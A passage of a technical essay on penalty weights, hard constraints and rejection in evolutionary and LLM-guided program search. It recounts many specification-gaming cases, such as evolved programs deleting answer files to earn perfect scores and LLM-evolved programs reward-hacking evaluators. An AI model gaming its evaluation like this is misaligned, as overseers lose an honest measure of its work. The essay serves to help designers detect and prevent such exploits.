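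Each of these gates measures something other than the number that was wrong. But each deals with only one fault, and a simulator may have many. William Punch ran the carbon search with physicists who supplied the energy model. After the first result, they changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping. The next search again found arrangements with very low energy, but these broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

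Lehman and colleagues describe a program that deleted all the files containing the correct answers, after which the comparison gave every program in the population a perfect score. The researchers saw many perfect solutions appear at once, although the programs were still broken. A gate requiring the files to exist would have prevented these false successes, but it would also have rejected every later candidate, good or bad, until someone restored the files.

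Even a test suite used as a gate can record a failure as a pass. Weimer describes a GenProg patch that made the PHP interpreter crash every time it ran. Two pieces of test software interpreted its exit code differently, so they recorded the crash as a success. Charles Ofria's digital organisms passed a gate on their replication rate by not replicating during the test.

#### When correcting the score opens another loophole

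In his experiments with jumping creatures, Peter Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, a run produced a tall tower that scored well without moving because its centre of gravity was already high.

Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. A tower that stands still scores nothing on this measure. Some of the new jumps scored nearly ten times better, and the creatures that made them were extremely tall. When he watched them, he saw that each had a heavy "head" on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and tipped over head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

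Both scores measured the height of some part of the body, and a tall creature can raise that height without jumping. A hard limit on body height would have limited both tricks, because a creature that tips over can lift its foot only about as far as its body is long. As in Sims's case, the limit would also have excluded any tall creature that could really jump.

An accurate measurement can also fail to show what the researcher wants to know. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat and which were poisonous. They changed the answers every generation so that evolution couldn't build them into the networks. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experiment always alternated between food and poison, so a network could get the right answer by reversing its previous one.

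The score counted correct choices accurately, but the networks were supposed to base those choices on the objects and didn't. That requirement would be difficult to write as a hard constraint. The researchers instead shuffled the order of the objects, which made the shortcut useless.

### Penalties that were too small

The remaining cause is the one that led bracket B to win. None of the 32 stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection is clearly an example of it.

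One recorded case is nearly the opposite of a degenerate solution. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism's score rose as it reached more of the trail and fell slightly when it stepped off. It could sense the nutrients beneath it and the turns in the trail, but not where the trail ended. The researchers therefore expected the best organisms to take one step past the end and receive one small penalty. In one run, an organism evolved a way to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end, with a perfect score.

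The organisms evolved a way to avoid a penalty that the researchers had expected them to incur. A hard constraint against leaving the trail would probably have made this search harder, because it would have rejected every early organism that strayed and the nearly perfect ones that went one step too far.

#### A search through 62 examples

The best-known wider list is Victoria Krakovna's *Specification Gaming Examples*. It covers machine learning in general and uses the definition in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which is close to the definition of reward hacking. An April 2024 copy has 62 entries. About two dozen concern evolution or artificial life, and 14 of them credit Lehman and colleagues, so the two collections overlap considerably.

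None of the 62 entries clearly describes a system that broke a requirement, received the penalty its designer had set, and still gained overall. The three closest entries all involve dying in a video game.

In Road Runner, a reinforcement-learning agent kills itself near the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. In Bubble Bobble, the game-playing algorithm PlayFun dies on purpose because it then reappears in a more useful place. Neither account mentions a penalty for dying, so these cases don't show that a designer set the penalty too low. Scoring any run with a death as zero would have removed the incentive in both games, but it would also have made learning very difficult, because agents die often early in training.

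In the third case, a team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops around a set of platforms. The agent learned to lure an enemy into jumping off the edge with it, and repeated this indefinitely. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life. If so, the agent regained each life it lost, and losing a life acted much like a penalty that was too small. A hard constraint that ended the run at the first death would have stopped this.

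Lehman and colleagues write instead that, for some unknown reason, the game didn't count the jump as a lost life. If so, the game's count of lives was wrong, and a gate that relied on it would not have caught the jump. Under either explanation, survival was part of the game's own rules rather than a requirement the researchers had added to the score.

#### Penalties avoided and penalties missing

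Other entries on Krakovna's list involve penalties, but the systems found ways to avoid them. In one, from reinforcement learning, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. The requirement was to avoid all collisions, but the sensors detected only those at the front, so a hard constraint that used the same sensors would also have failed.

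In another case, an evolutionary search over players for a strategy game was more likely to remove players that lost. Several players evolved ways to crash the game, which broke the requirement to play it properly but didn't count as a defeat. A hard constraint that treated a crash as a failure would have stopped them, provided that the program could identify which player had caused it.

Other entries lacked a penalty. A reinforcement-learning agent on a simulated bicycle earned rewards for staying upright and for moving towards a goal, but lost nothing for moving away. It learned to ride in circles. Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre towards the goal. A loop that takes it 10 metres closer and 10 metres back then earns 10 points per lap, and it can repeat the loop forever. If it also loses one point for each metre away, its net reward per lap is zero.

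For the bicycle, a soft penalty is better than a hard constraint, because a rule that disqualified any movement away from the goal would also forbid a detour around an obstacle. The list includes another reinforcement learning example, a game of hide-and-seek. When the designers had not penalized leaving the play area, the hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly.

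#### Why so few cases are on record

The two collections therefore contain no clear example of a penalty that was too small and one possible example from evolution. Others may exist elsewhere, and there is good reason to expect collections like these to miss them. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna says she wanted behaviour that is clearly a hack, not just a suboptimal solution. A bracket that is 2 kg overweight because of a low penalty looks merely suboptimal. It is also less interesting to read about than a creature that falls over or a lens as long as a tennis court.

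Such a failure may also be easier to notice and correct. If the evaluator records each penalty separately, the violation appears in the winner's results. An engineer can then double the weight and rerun the search without ever reporting the failure. By contrast, the only signs of a problem in the output of Sims's and Feldt's evaluators were surprisingly good scores or behaviour that looked wrong.

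One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks gives indirect evidence that searches come under pressure to break requirements of this kind. The evolved program had to run computing jobs on cheap cloud machines that might become unavailable at any moment, and it counted as valid only if every job met its deadline. Between the fifth and twelfth iterations, the search tried programs that cut costs aggressively. These looked promising at first but then fell so far behind that they missed deadlines, and the search moved on to more cautious designs.

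Some of those programs might have won if the search had penalized each missed deadline instead of using a gate. The case shows that breaking the requirement offered an advantage, which the gate removed.

### What the stories can establish

The collections are strong evidence that exploitation happens in many kinds of search. Their examples date from 1994 to 2025 and come from optics, chemistry, robotics, software repair and cloud computing. The exploited evaluators include hand-written simulators and test suites that experienced programmers had used for years. A mature field or a simple task therefore doesn't guarantee that a new evaluator is safe.

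We can't tell from these stories how often degenerate solutions occur. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising results and chose what they call a "greatest hits" selection, so they did not collect the runs in which the search solved the problem as intended. Some of the 32 stories aren't failures, including the one about the step-counting organism and a group about evolved designs that resemble living things.

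Lehman and colleagues' stories show that many kinds of task are vulnerable to such surprises. The group suggests that the diversity of the stories also shows how common the surprises are, but a task that fails once in ten runs and a task that fails once in ten thousand can each result in one story. The group also says that digital evolution probably surprises people most often through a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what they selected for. This is an informed opinion about the kinds of surprise, and it doesn't estimate how many runs contain one.

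In the Berkeley study, Cheng and colleagues describe reward hacking on four of the ten tasks: the load balancer, the data transfer, the task with the deleted memory limit, and one on which programs skipped a stage of the evaluation. Their main comparison made 18 runs per task (three systems, two language models, and three repetitions). A single bad run would be enough to put a task among the four, so four in ten is not the chance that a run will fail.

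Estimating how often an exploit wins requires records of the ordinary runs as well. Oved and colleagues could give a rate for the scheduling exploit because they had logged every run, including those in which it didn't win.

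## When to use a penalty, how to set its weight, and when no weight works

A penalty suits a requirement if the designer would accept a unit of violation in exchange for some gain in score. The smallest gain the designer would accept is the penalty weight. If an overweight bracket only means that the fitter has to borrow a hoist for half an hour, the designer can name a figure, perhaps 5 kilonewtons per excess kilogram. A legal limit has no correct penalty weight, because no gain in score would make breaking it acceptable.

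Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction for training neural networks. They argue that a quantity that must stay on one side of a meaningful threshold should be a constraint, and that adding it to the objective with a fixed coefficient is often the wrong default. Their main reason is that the coefficient changes which problem the computer solves. Unlike a bad learning rate, which usually gives a poor solution to the right problem, a bad coefficient can give an excellent solution to a different problem. A threshold such as "at most 10 kg" also keeps its meaning on a new task, while the effect of a coefficient of 5 depends on the scale of the score.

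Penalties suit preferences, such as keeping a network's parameters small, where nobody can name a threshold that matters. A hard limit there would accept one network and reject a nearly identical one for no good reason. Penalties are also simple, and often adequate after moderate tuning.

A penalty can still guide the search when the final answer must be valid. If its weight is so large that no invalid candidate can win, the best candidate under the penalty is also the best under a hard constraint. Mathematicians call such penalties exact and have studied whether a large enough weight exists.

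### When a finite weight is enough

When maximising −(x−3)² subject to x ≤ 1, the best valid x is 1, which scores −4. Without the constraint, the best x is 3, which scores 0. The slope of the score at x = 1 is −2(1−3) = 4, so moving slightly past the limit gains 4 points per unit of x. This slope is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best valid score rises as the designer relaxes the limit slightly.

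A linear penalty subtracts w for every unit by which x exceeds 1. Past the limit, the penalised score is −(x−3)² − w(x−1), which peaks at x = 3 − w/2. With w = 3, the best x is 1.5. With w = 5, the formula gives 0.5, but the penalty doesn't apply below 1, so the best x is exactly 1. The table compares this linear penalty with a squared one, w(x−1)².

| Weight w | Best x, linear penalty | Best x, squared penalty |
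|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.02 |

*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) defines a penalty as exact at a solution if some finite weight makes that solution a local optimum of the penalised problem. It calls the smallest such weight the least exact penalty parameter. In this example, the parameter is 4, the same as the multiplier.

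The squared penalty never brings the best x down to the limit of 1, because the square is almost flat near the limit. The best x is 1 + 2/(1+w), which is above 1 for every finite w. The Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *Lecture 16* prove that if the weights grow without limit, any point that the successive optima converge to solves the original problem. The proof assumes continuous functions and the true optimum at every weight, and an evolutionary search guarantees neither. A designer who prefers the squared penalty can instead code a stricter limit. With w = 10 and a coded limit of 0.8, the search stops at exactly 1, but choosing 0.8 requires knowing the slope.

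#### From neighbouring candidates to all of them

The multiplier describes only what happens just past the limit. It guarantees that x = 1 beats its close neighbours, but not that it beats a distant candidate with a very high score. *A Unified Approach to the Global Exactness of Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian* (2017) formalises this difference. A linear penalty is exact over the whole search space only if it is locally exact at every best solution and meets a further condition.

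The weight needed globally follows from the price comparison for a single pair of candidates. Writing s* for the best valid score, w must be at least as large as the largest value of

(s(x) − s*) / v(x)

over all invalid candidates x. If w only equals this value, an invalid candidate may tie, so a cautious designer goes slightly above it. In the example, the gain over the best valid score is 4 − (x−3)², which factorises as (5−x)(x−1). Dividing by the violation, x−1, leaves 5−x, which approaches 4 near the limit and is smaller everywhere else. The local and global thresholds therefore agree.

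But suppose a bug in the evaluator returns a score of 1,000 at x = 11, where the violation is 10. The ratio for this candidate is (1,000 + 4)/10 = 100.4, so the global threshold rises from 4 to 100.4. With w = 5, the valid solution still beats everything near it, but loses to the candidate at x = 11, which has a penalized score of 950. A test that tried only values of x close to 1 would miss this.

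If the bug lets a candidate's recorded score rise without limit while the violation stays at 10, the ratio has no maximum and no weight is large enough. This can happen in ordinary code. For example, a division by zero may produce the floating-point value infinity, which is still infinity after subtracting any finite penalty.

A sufficient weight is easy to find when the score has an upper bound and violations have a minimum size. For example, if a program's score always lies between 0 and 1 and its violation is the number of tests it fails, an invalid program has a violation of at least 1 and can outscore a valid one by at most 1 point before the penalty. Any weight above 1 therefore ranks every valid program ahead of every invalid one. The bound must hold for every score the evaluator returns, even when a candidate makes it malfunction.

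### Penalising the violation or the whole quantity

The penalties so far have subtracted only for the excess, but some designers subtract a multiple of the whole constrained quantity, such as the total mass. Ramirez and colleagues criticise this second practice. They give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best valid x is where sin x equals ε. For ε = 0.5, this is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

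The fixed-coefficient version minimises cos x + c·sin x. This sum is concave on the interval, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the search ends at π/2, which badly violates the constraint because the sine is 1. If c is above 1, it ends at 0, which is valid but has the worst possible cosine. No coefficient gives π/6, not even the Lagrange multiplier, ε/√(1−ε²), which is about 0.58 here.

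Ramirez and colleagues also prove that the method works if the objective and the constraint functions are convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. In that case, using the multiplier as the coefficient makes the constrained solution optimal. Few of the problems people use evolutionary search for are convex.

A penalty can work in this example if it applies only to the violation. The function is then cos x + w·max(0, sin x − 0.5). Up to π/6 there is no penalty, and the cosine falls to 0.87. Beyond π/6 the function is again an arch, so its minimum there is at one of its ends, and the far end has the value w/2. The constrained solution, at π/6, is therefore the overall minimum if w/2 is greater than 0.87, or w is greater than about 1.73.

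The global threshold is three times the local multiplier of 0.58. At any weight between the two, π/6 beats its neighbours but loses to π/2, so the outcome depends on whether the search reaches the far end. The ratio of the threshold to the multiplier is (1+ε)/ε, so it grows as the limit ε tightens, reaching 11 at ε = 0.1.

Ramirez and colleagues say in a footnote that their critique does not apply to classical methods that penalise violations, so the cosine example is not an argument against the formula s(x) − w·v(x). The objection about softening a requirement still applies whenever w is too small.

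The same problem arises with the bracket. Bracket A weighs 9.5 kg and holds 40 kilonewtons, B weighs 12 kg and holds 52, and a new bracket, D, weighs 6 kg and holds 25. A is the best design within the 10 kg limit. If the designer subtracts c from the load in kilonewtons for every kilogram of total mass, A beats B only when c is above 4.8 and beats D only when c is below about 4.3, so A never scores highest. If the designer subtracts c only for each kilogram above 10, A scores highest whenever c is above 6.

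### Weights that change during the run

The right weight is usually unknown, so researchers have tried many ways of changing the weight during the search. *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) surveys several families of these methods, most of which replace the one unknown weight with two or more unknown parameters.

#### Static weights

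A static weight stays the same throughout the run. It is the simplest choice and the easiest to reason about, because a candidate's penalised score doesn't depend on when the search found it. It fails if the weight is wrong or becomes wrong as scores improve.

Homaifar and colleagues refined the static penalty by dividing violations into levels, with a larger coefficient for each higher level. But Coello Coello points out that this method requires m(2l+1) parameters for m constraints with l levels each, so six constraints with two levels each need 30.

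#### Dynamic weights

A dynamic weight depends on the generation number and normally rises with it. Joines and Houck multiplied the summed violations by (C·t)^α, where t is the generation number, with C set to 0.5 and α to 1 or 2. With α = 2, the weight is 25 at generation 10 and 2,500 at generation 100. Invalid candidates can therefore survive early in the run and lead to better ones, but they are unlikely to survive later.

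The schedule has to suit the problem. According to Coello Coello, later tests of this formula usually ended either on an invalid solution or on a valid one far from the best. Runarsson and Yao (2000) explain in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* that while a rising weight is still low, selection drives the population towards the best solution of the unconstrained problem. This helps if the best valid solution is nearby but misleads the search if it is far away. In the bracket search, thick solid plates might take over the first generations, and the ribbed shapes that hold the most at 10 kg could die out before the penalty weight is high enough to matter.

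Some schedules borrow from simulated annealing, a search method with a "temperature" that falls over time. Michalewicz and Attia multiplied squared violations by 1/(2τ) and lowered the temperature τ from 1 to 0.000001, dividing it by 10 at each stage. The weight therefore rose from 0.5 to 500,000 in six steps. Coello Coello calls the method extremely sensitive to this schedule. Joines and Houck also tried a penalty that grew exponentially with the violation, and it sometimes exceeded the largest number the computer could represent. With their constants, a violation of 142 units at generation 100 would overflow standard double precision.

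#### Adaptive weights

An adaptive weight changes during the run according to what the search finds. Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule uses the best candidate from each of the last k generations. If all of these were invalid, the weight is multiplied by β₂. If all were valid, it is divided by a different factor, β₁. Otherwise it stays the same. The designer doesn't have to guess the final weight, and the search tends to stay near the boundary of the valid region, where the best solution often lies.

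With k = 10, the rule raises the weight only after an invalid candidate has led for ten generations. Under tournament selection, that can be long enough for the candidate to fill most of the population. If the evaluator records an exploit as valid, a run of these wins makes the rule lower the weight instead.

Smith and Tate's rule, which Coit and Smith refined, uses scores as well. With higher scores better and one constraint, the penalty is

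(best score of any candidate − best valid score) × (v/T)^k

where T is a distance from validity that the designer regards as close, and k here sets the severity. A candidate with a violation of exactly T loses the whole gap between the two best scores, so it cannot overtake the best valid candidate. Nor can any candidate with a larger violation. The buggy candidate at x = 11 shows the effect. With T = 1 and k = 2, its penalty is 1,004 × 100, which far exceeds its 1,000 points. No fixed weight adjusts to the size of a bug in this way.

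The protection stops at T, so violations smaller than T can still win. The bug also raises the penalty on every other invalid candidate. A harmless candidate 0.1 over the limit would lose 10 points, even though it gained less than half a point by crossing the limit. Coello Coello notes the opposite danger, that if the best candidate overall is valid, the gap is zero and no invalid candidate in that generation is penalized.

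Coello Coello's own method evolves the weights in a second population. Each set of weights gets its own search, and its fitness depends on the number and quality of valid candidates in that search. He excluded invalid candidates from this calculation because very low weights would otherwise have won by letting invalid candidates keep their high scores, and the search over weights could have exploited the penalty just as the search over candidates does.

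Crossley and Williams compared six penalty coefficients, one of them constant, on four engineering problems. The changing coefficients did better than the constant one, and one that rose linearly with the generation number did best overall. No single coefficient was best on every problem, so the study supports trying a changing coefficient but doesn't identify which one to use. Rahimi and colleagues raise similar complaints about the parameters of most of these families.

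#### Lagrangian weights

Lagrangian methods, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend for large neural networks, adjust the weight in proportion to the current violation. For the bracket, the rule would be

new w = max(0, w + η × (mass − 10))

where η is a step size and the mass is that of the current best bracket. With η = 0.5, a 12 kg bracket raises the weight from 5 to 6, and a 9.5 kg bracket then lowers it by 0.25. The designer states the limit in kilograms and leaves the exchange rate to the rule.

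Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a small classifier that had to assign at least 70% of its inputs to one class. They tried 19 positive values, from 0.0001 to 100, first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for the Lagrangian rule. Only one fixed coefficient, 2.15, gave an intermediate share, 76%. The others left the share near 50% or pushed it to about 100%. With the Lagrangian rule, 15 of the 19 step sizes ended within 0.25 percentage points of the target, although three of those finished at 69.75%, which would violate a hard constraint.

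The comparison is somewhat biased toward the Lagrangian rule. The fixed coefficient rewarded every extra input in the class, even above 70%, so it had the same defect as the coefficient on total mass. The experiment did not include a fixed penalty on the shortfall alone, which would have represented evolutionary designers' usual formula more fairly.

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) describe a problem with Lagrangian weights in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*. The weight grows while a network breaks its constraint and stays high after the network satisfies it, so training pushes the network further inside the limit than necessary. They reset the weight to zero as soon as the constraint holds, and report that this may leave slight violations but kept their networks close to the target. In an evolutionary search, resetting the weight to zero would let every overweight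 bracket compete again without a penalty.

The weight w can also oscillate. The usual Lagrangian term rewards being under the limit as well as penalising being over it, so for a fixed w it ranks the brackets exactly as a coefficient on total mass does. B wins when w is just below 4.5, and D wins when it is just above. B, at 12 kg, is over the limit, so w rises until D wins. D, at 6 kg, is under the limit, so w falls until B wins again, and A is never selected. Ramirez and colleagues describe the same behaviour in the cosine example under ordinary gradient steps. The augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty, stops the oscillation in that example. With an equivalent method, they recovered the correct solution at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

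A simpler fix for the brackets is to penalize only the excess mass and never lower the weight. The weight then rises while B wins, passes 6, and stops rising once A takes over. The same rule would be slow against the evaluator bug. With a step size of 0.1, a violation of 10 adds 1 to the weight per generation, so raising the weight from 5 to 100.4 would take about 95 generations, during which candidates that exploit the bug would keep reproducing.

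### Weights that were too low or too high

*Some Guidelines for Genetic Algorithms with Penalty Functions* (Richardson, Palmer and colleagues, 1989) gives the classic advice. As Coello Coello summarises it, penalties based on a candidate's distance from validity work better than penalties that only count broken constraints. When a problem has few constraints and few valid solutions, counting is unlikely to produce any solution. A good penalty should be close to the expected "completion cost", the cost of making the candidate valid, and should not often fall below it.

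For a bracket, we can treat the completion cost as the load lost by trimming the design to 10 kg. Suppose trimming bracket B reduces its load from 52 to 41 kilonewtons, a completion cost of 11. At 5 per kilogram, the penalty is only 10, so the overweight version scores 42 and ranks above the repaired one. A penalty of 12 would reverse the ranking, but nobody knows the completion cost without doing the repair.

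Later researchers arrived at the minimum penalty rule, which is to keep the penalty just above the level below which invalid solutions become optimal. Coello Coello explains that if the penalty is too low, the search spends too much time on invalid candidates. If it is too high, the population moves quickly into the interior of the valid region and has trouble returning to the boundary. When the valid region consists of separate islands, a high penalty also stops the search from crossing between them. He adds that the rule is hard to follow because in many problems nobody knows where the boundary is.

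The rule becomes more awkward when the evaluator has a bug. In the earlier example, the minimum sufficient weight was 4 for correctly scored candidates but 100.4 with the bug included. A designer who followed the rule strictly would have to penalise every near miss about 25 times as heavily as necessary because of one faulty measurement.

Runarsson and Yao show which changes of weight have any effect. For two candidates, they define a critical penalty coefficient, the weight at which the pair swaps places. It is the difference in score divided by the difference in violation. For the original three brackets, the critical values are about 2.7 for B and C, 4 for A and C, and 6 for A and B. The ranking is therefore

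- C, B, A for a weight below 2.7
- B, C, A between 2.7 and 4
- B, A, C between 4 and 6
- A, B, C above 6

Under tournament selection, raising the weight from 7 to 7,000 changes nothing in this population. Runarsson and Yao call the lowest range of weights underpenalisation, because only the score matters there, and the highest range overpenalisation, because the violation alone decides every comparison that involves an invalid candidate. Each new generation has different critical values, so a fixed weight can fall in a different range from one generation to the next.

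#### Retraining a network to find the weight

Ramirez and colleagues trained a small image classifier seven times to find a penalty weight that left about half of its available connections in use. The penalty, which they added to the training loss, was a fixed coefficient times the expected number of connections in use. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% in use, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly tried an intermediate value on a logarithmic scale, retraining the network each time. These five runs left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5% in use.

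The last result is good enough for "about half" but would fail a strict limit of 50%. The paper also says that the overshoot to 25.3% hurts performance, but training accuracy was 99.97% there and 99.99% in the final run. On such an easy task, the example is better evidence that tuning takes a lot of effort than that too high a weight does harm.

Larger networks made the tuning harder. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18, more than 80% of the network stayed active across several orders of magnitude of the penalty weight, then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. Doubling the weight after each failure could skip the useful range. Both experiments used gradient-based training and penalised the whole quantity, so the numbers do not transfer to evolution, but anyone retuning a weight in evolutionary search also has to run a complete search each time.

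#### Collisions in an evolving robot

In *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success*, Wahby and Hamann (2015) evolved neural networks to reverse a small car-like robot into a parking space. They penalized collisions because crashes can damage a real robot. In simulation, they tried eight crash penalties from 0 to 3, with 50 runs for each. Each run had 60 generations of 30 controllers, or 1,800 trials.

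Higher penalties reduced the number of collisions. Up to a penalty of 1, the best controllers still parked well, but a run could still have more than 400 collisions, over a fifth of all trials. Above 1, the fitness of the best controllers fell. None of the eight penalty values gave both good parking and few crashes. Parking may have worsened less than the fall in fitness suggests, because fitness included the crash penalty, which would have lowered the score of any best controller that still crashed.

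A crash also ended the trial, so the controller avoided any later penalties for stopping or drifting away from the wall. Part of the crash penalty may only have cancelled this advantage.

Wahby and Hamann then evolved controllers on the physical robot with penalties of 0.4 and 1. About half of all trials ended in a collision. They considered this a good result, since the first controllers are random and the penalty takes several generations to have an effect. But if no trial may damage the robot, a penalty of any weight comes too late, because the evaluator subtracts it after the crash. A gate on the finished trial would also come too late. They mention the alternative of a protective layer that monitors the controller's commands and stops the robot before impact.

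### Raising the weight

Google Cloud's advice to raise the weight substantially is sound when the evaluator measures violations correctly and the gain from violating the constraint is limited. Some finite weight then works, and the designer can estimate it from the logs. For each invalid candidate so far, the designer subtracts the best valid score from the candidate's unpenalised score and divides the result by the size of the violation. The largest of these values is the smallest weight that would have kept every invalid candidate from scoring above the best valid one. Adding a margin allows for candidates the search has not yet found, though nobody can know in advance how large it should be.

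These ratios also help you decide whether to raise the weight at all. If they have stayed around 4 for a hundred generations and one candidate suddenly reaches 100.4, a bug is more likely than a brilliant design. Raising the weight to 101 would remove that candidate from the lead, but a later candidate could exploit the same bug with a smaller violation. If that violation were 1, offsetting the same 1,000 points would take a weight of 1,004.

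When a constraint is only a preference, raising the weight until violations disappear removes the trade-off the penalty was meant to allow. When it is a strict requirement, a high weight does less harm than a violation in the final product, so the designer can reasonably err on the high side and watch for a search that stalls. Ranking all valid candidates above invalid ones achieves the same order without a weight. With either method, the designer has to test the winner against the limit, because a candidate can have a good penalised score and still violate it.

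Raising the penalty weight doesn't help when the evaluator records zero violation for a candidate that breaks the constraint, as it did for the airline-ticket strategies in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It also doesn't help when a candidate can raise its score without limit. In either case, the designer has to fix the measurement or find an independent check that rejects the candidate regardless of its score.

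## Rejecting invalid candidates outright, and what it costs the search

The simplest way to enforce a hard constraint is the death penalty, which discards every invalid candidate. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (Chehouri, Younes and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that then generates new candidates until it finds a valid replacement. Other versions continue with only the remaining valid candidates.

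Rejection needs no penalty weight because it discards every candidate with a detected violation, whatever its score. It would discard the candidate that an evaluator bug had credited with 1,000 points, even if the bug had made the score infinite. If the check misses a violation, as it did for the bracket with negative thickness, the candidate keeps its full score.

### Gates that turn into penalties

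Many evaluators reject a candidate by scoring it zero. Like the failure score of −10,000 in Google Cloud's manual, a zero does not enforce a hard constraint if valid candidates can score below it. It also does not enforce one if the search can use a zero-scoring candidate as a parent.

Valid candidates can have negative scores in ordinary tasks. One of Cheng and colleagues' ten problems was to control how fast computers in a data centre send data to each other. The score was e^(throughput − 20) minus a hundredth of the queue length, with throughput in gigabits per second. At a throughput of 20 the first term is 1, so a valid program with a queue length above 100 scores less than zero. An evaluator that gave zero to programs that failed to compile would rank those programs above this valid one.

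Whether a zero-scoring candidate can become a parent depends on the selection method. Proportionate selection never picks one, but tournament selection can. If 90 of 100 candidates are invalid and score zero, 81% of tournaments of two contain only invalid candidates, so an invalid candidate becomes a parent. Program databases can also select zero-scoring candidates. OpenEvolve, for example, chooses some parents at random.

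Averaging can also turn a hard constraint into a soft penalty. Suppose an evaluator runs each program on ten tests, gives it zero on any test where its output is invalid, and averages the ten scores. A program that scores 1.0 on every test averages 1.0. Another program produces invalid output on one test but scores 1.2 on the other nine, so it averages 1.08 and ranks higher.

If a failed test simply scores zero, failing one of n tests raises a program's average whenever it lifts the scores on the others by more than 1/(n − 1). That threshold is about 11% for ten tests and about 1% for a hundred, so adding tests, which normally makes an evaluator stricter, reduces the penalty for failing one of them. Cheng and colleagues' cloud-scheduling task used 106 records of machine prices and availability, and its evaluator rejected any program that missed a deadline. If it had instead given zero for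 each record with a missed deadline, a program could have failed one record and still won by doing 1% better on the rest.

The result is worse if the code skips failed tests instead of counting them as zero. The program that failed one test would then average 1.2, and a program could raise its average by failing the tests where it would otherwise score lowest.

A limit can also have too little effect when it is only one term in a weighted sum. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, the program reorders a database table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. The score is 0.95 times the share of text reused, plus 0.05/(1 + running time). If the time is in seconds, a program that takes 600 seconds instead of 2.6 loses only about 0.014 points. Raising the reused share by 1.5 percentage points would make up the loss. To rule out such a slow program, the evaluator needs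 a separate time limit.

### Keeping invalid candidates out

The remedy for all of these faults is to record validity separately from the score:

```
results = [evaluate(candidate, test) for test in tests]
if all(r.valid for r in results):
    database.add(candidate, mean(r.score for r in results))
else:
    log.add(candidate, results)
```

This code averages the scores only if the candidate is valid on every test. Invalid candidates go into a log, where an engineer can read them but the search cannot select them as parents or winners. The function that sets `r.valid` should return false after a crash, a timeout or a missing measurement. The rule "accept if the mass is at most 10" is safer than "reject if the mass is above 10", because a failed calculation may return NaN ("not a number"). Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the first rule rejects the candidate and the second accepts it.

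Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow the same principle in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. Their system, CacheCraft, evolves programs that choose which parts of a language model's stored data to keep when memory is short. Before scoring a program, the evaluator checks that it returns the right number of positions, all distinct and within range. It records a failure as "invalid output" rather than low quality. The researchers tightened these checks after some programs scored well by keeping everything.

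If a framework accepts only a number from the evaluator, minus infinity is a safer score for an invalid candidate than zero or −10,000, because any average that includes it is also minus infinity. But a candidate with that score can still win a tournament against other invalid candidates, so the designer also has to exclude it from selection. Before the search, the designer can test this by submitting an invalid candidate with an enormous unpenalised score and confirming that it never becomes a parent or the recorded best.

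### What the search loses

Rahimi and colleagues criticise the death penalty for using no information from invalid candidates, and they say the consequences include many evaluations and a low success rate. How much this matters depends on how common valid candidates are and how they are arranged in the search space.

#### Near misses and the first valid candidate

A 10.1 kg bracket may need only a slightly thinner plate to become the best design so far, but a search that rejects every bracket over 10 kg cannot use it as a starting point.

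This loss is greatest at the beginning, when there may be no valid candidates at all. If a design has to meet six independent constraints, and one random candidate in ten meets each, only one in a million meets all six. Ten thousand random draws have about a 1% chance of including a valid candidate, and an even chance takes about 700,000 draws. A search with penalties can satisfy the constraints one at a time, because each step improves the score, but under outright rejection a random draw has to satisfy all six at once. Chehouri and colleagues describe the death penalty as a lengthy process with a high risk of stagnating.

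Constraints that require an exact value are especially hard to satisfy. If random brackets have masses spread evenly between 5 and 30 kg, almost none will weigh exactly 10 kg. The usual solution, which Chehouri and colleagues also use, is to allow a small tolerance. With a tolerance of one gram either way, one bracket in 12,500 would pass.

A designer who already has a valid candidate can avoid the initial wait by starting the search with it. The bracket search could begin with the workshop's current design. Program evolution usually begins with a working program, so its first parent is already valid.

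Later in the run, the extra computation depends on what fraction of new candidates are valid and how much computation each check takes. If one in twenty is valid, filling eighty places takes about 1,600 attempts. This is manageable when the check only adds up the masses of the parts, because the search can reject overweight brackets before simulating them. When checking validity requires the full simulation, each rejected candidate takes as much computation as an accepted one.

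#### Solutions at the limit

The best valid bracket will probably weigh just under 10 kg, and if the search rejects every bracket over the limit, it can approach that weight only from the lighter side. Rahimi and colleagues say a population should keep some invalid candidates so that it can converge on a solution at the boundary. For example, a 10.3 kg bracket with a better arrangement of ribs could combine with a plainer 9.4 kg bracket to produce a strong one just under the limit.

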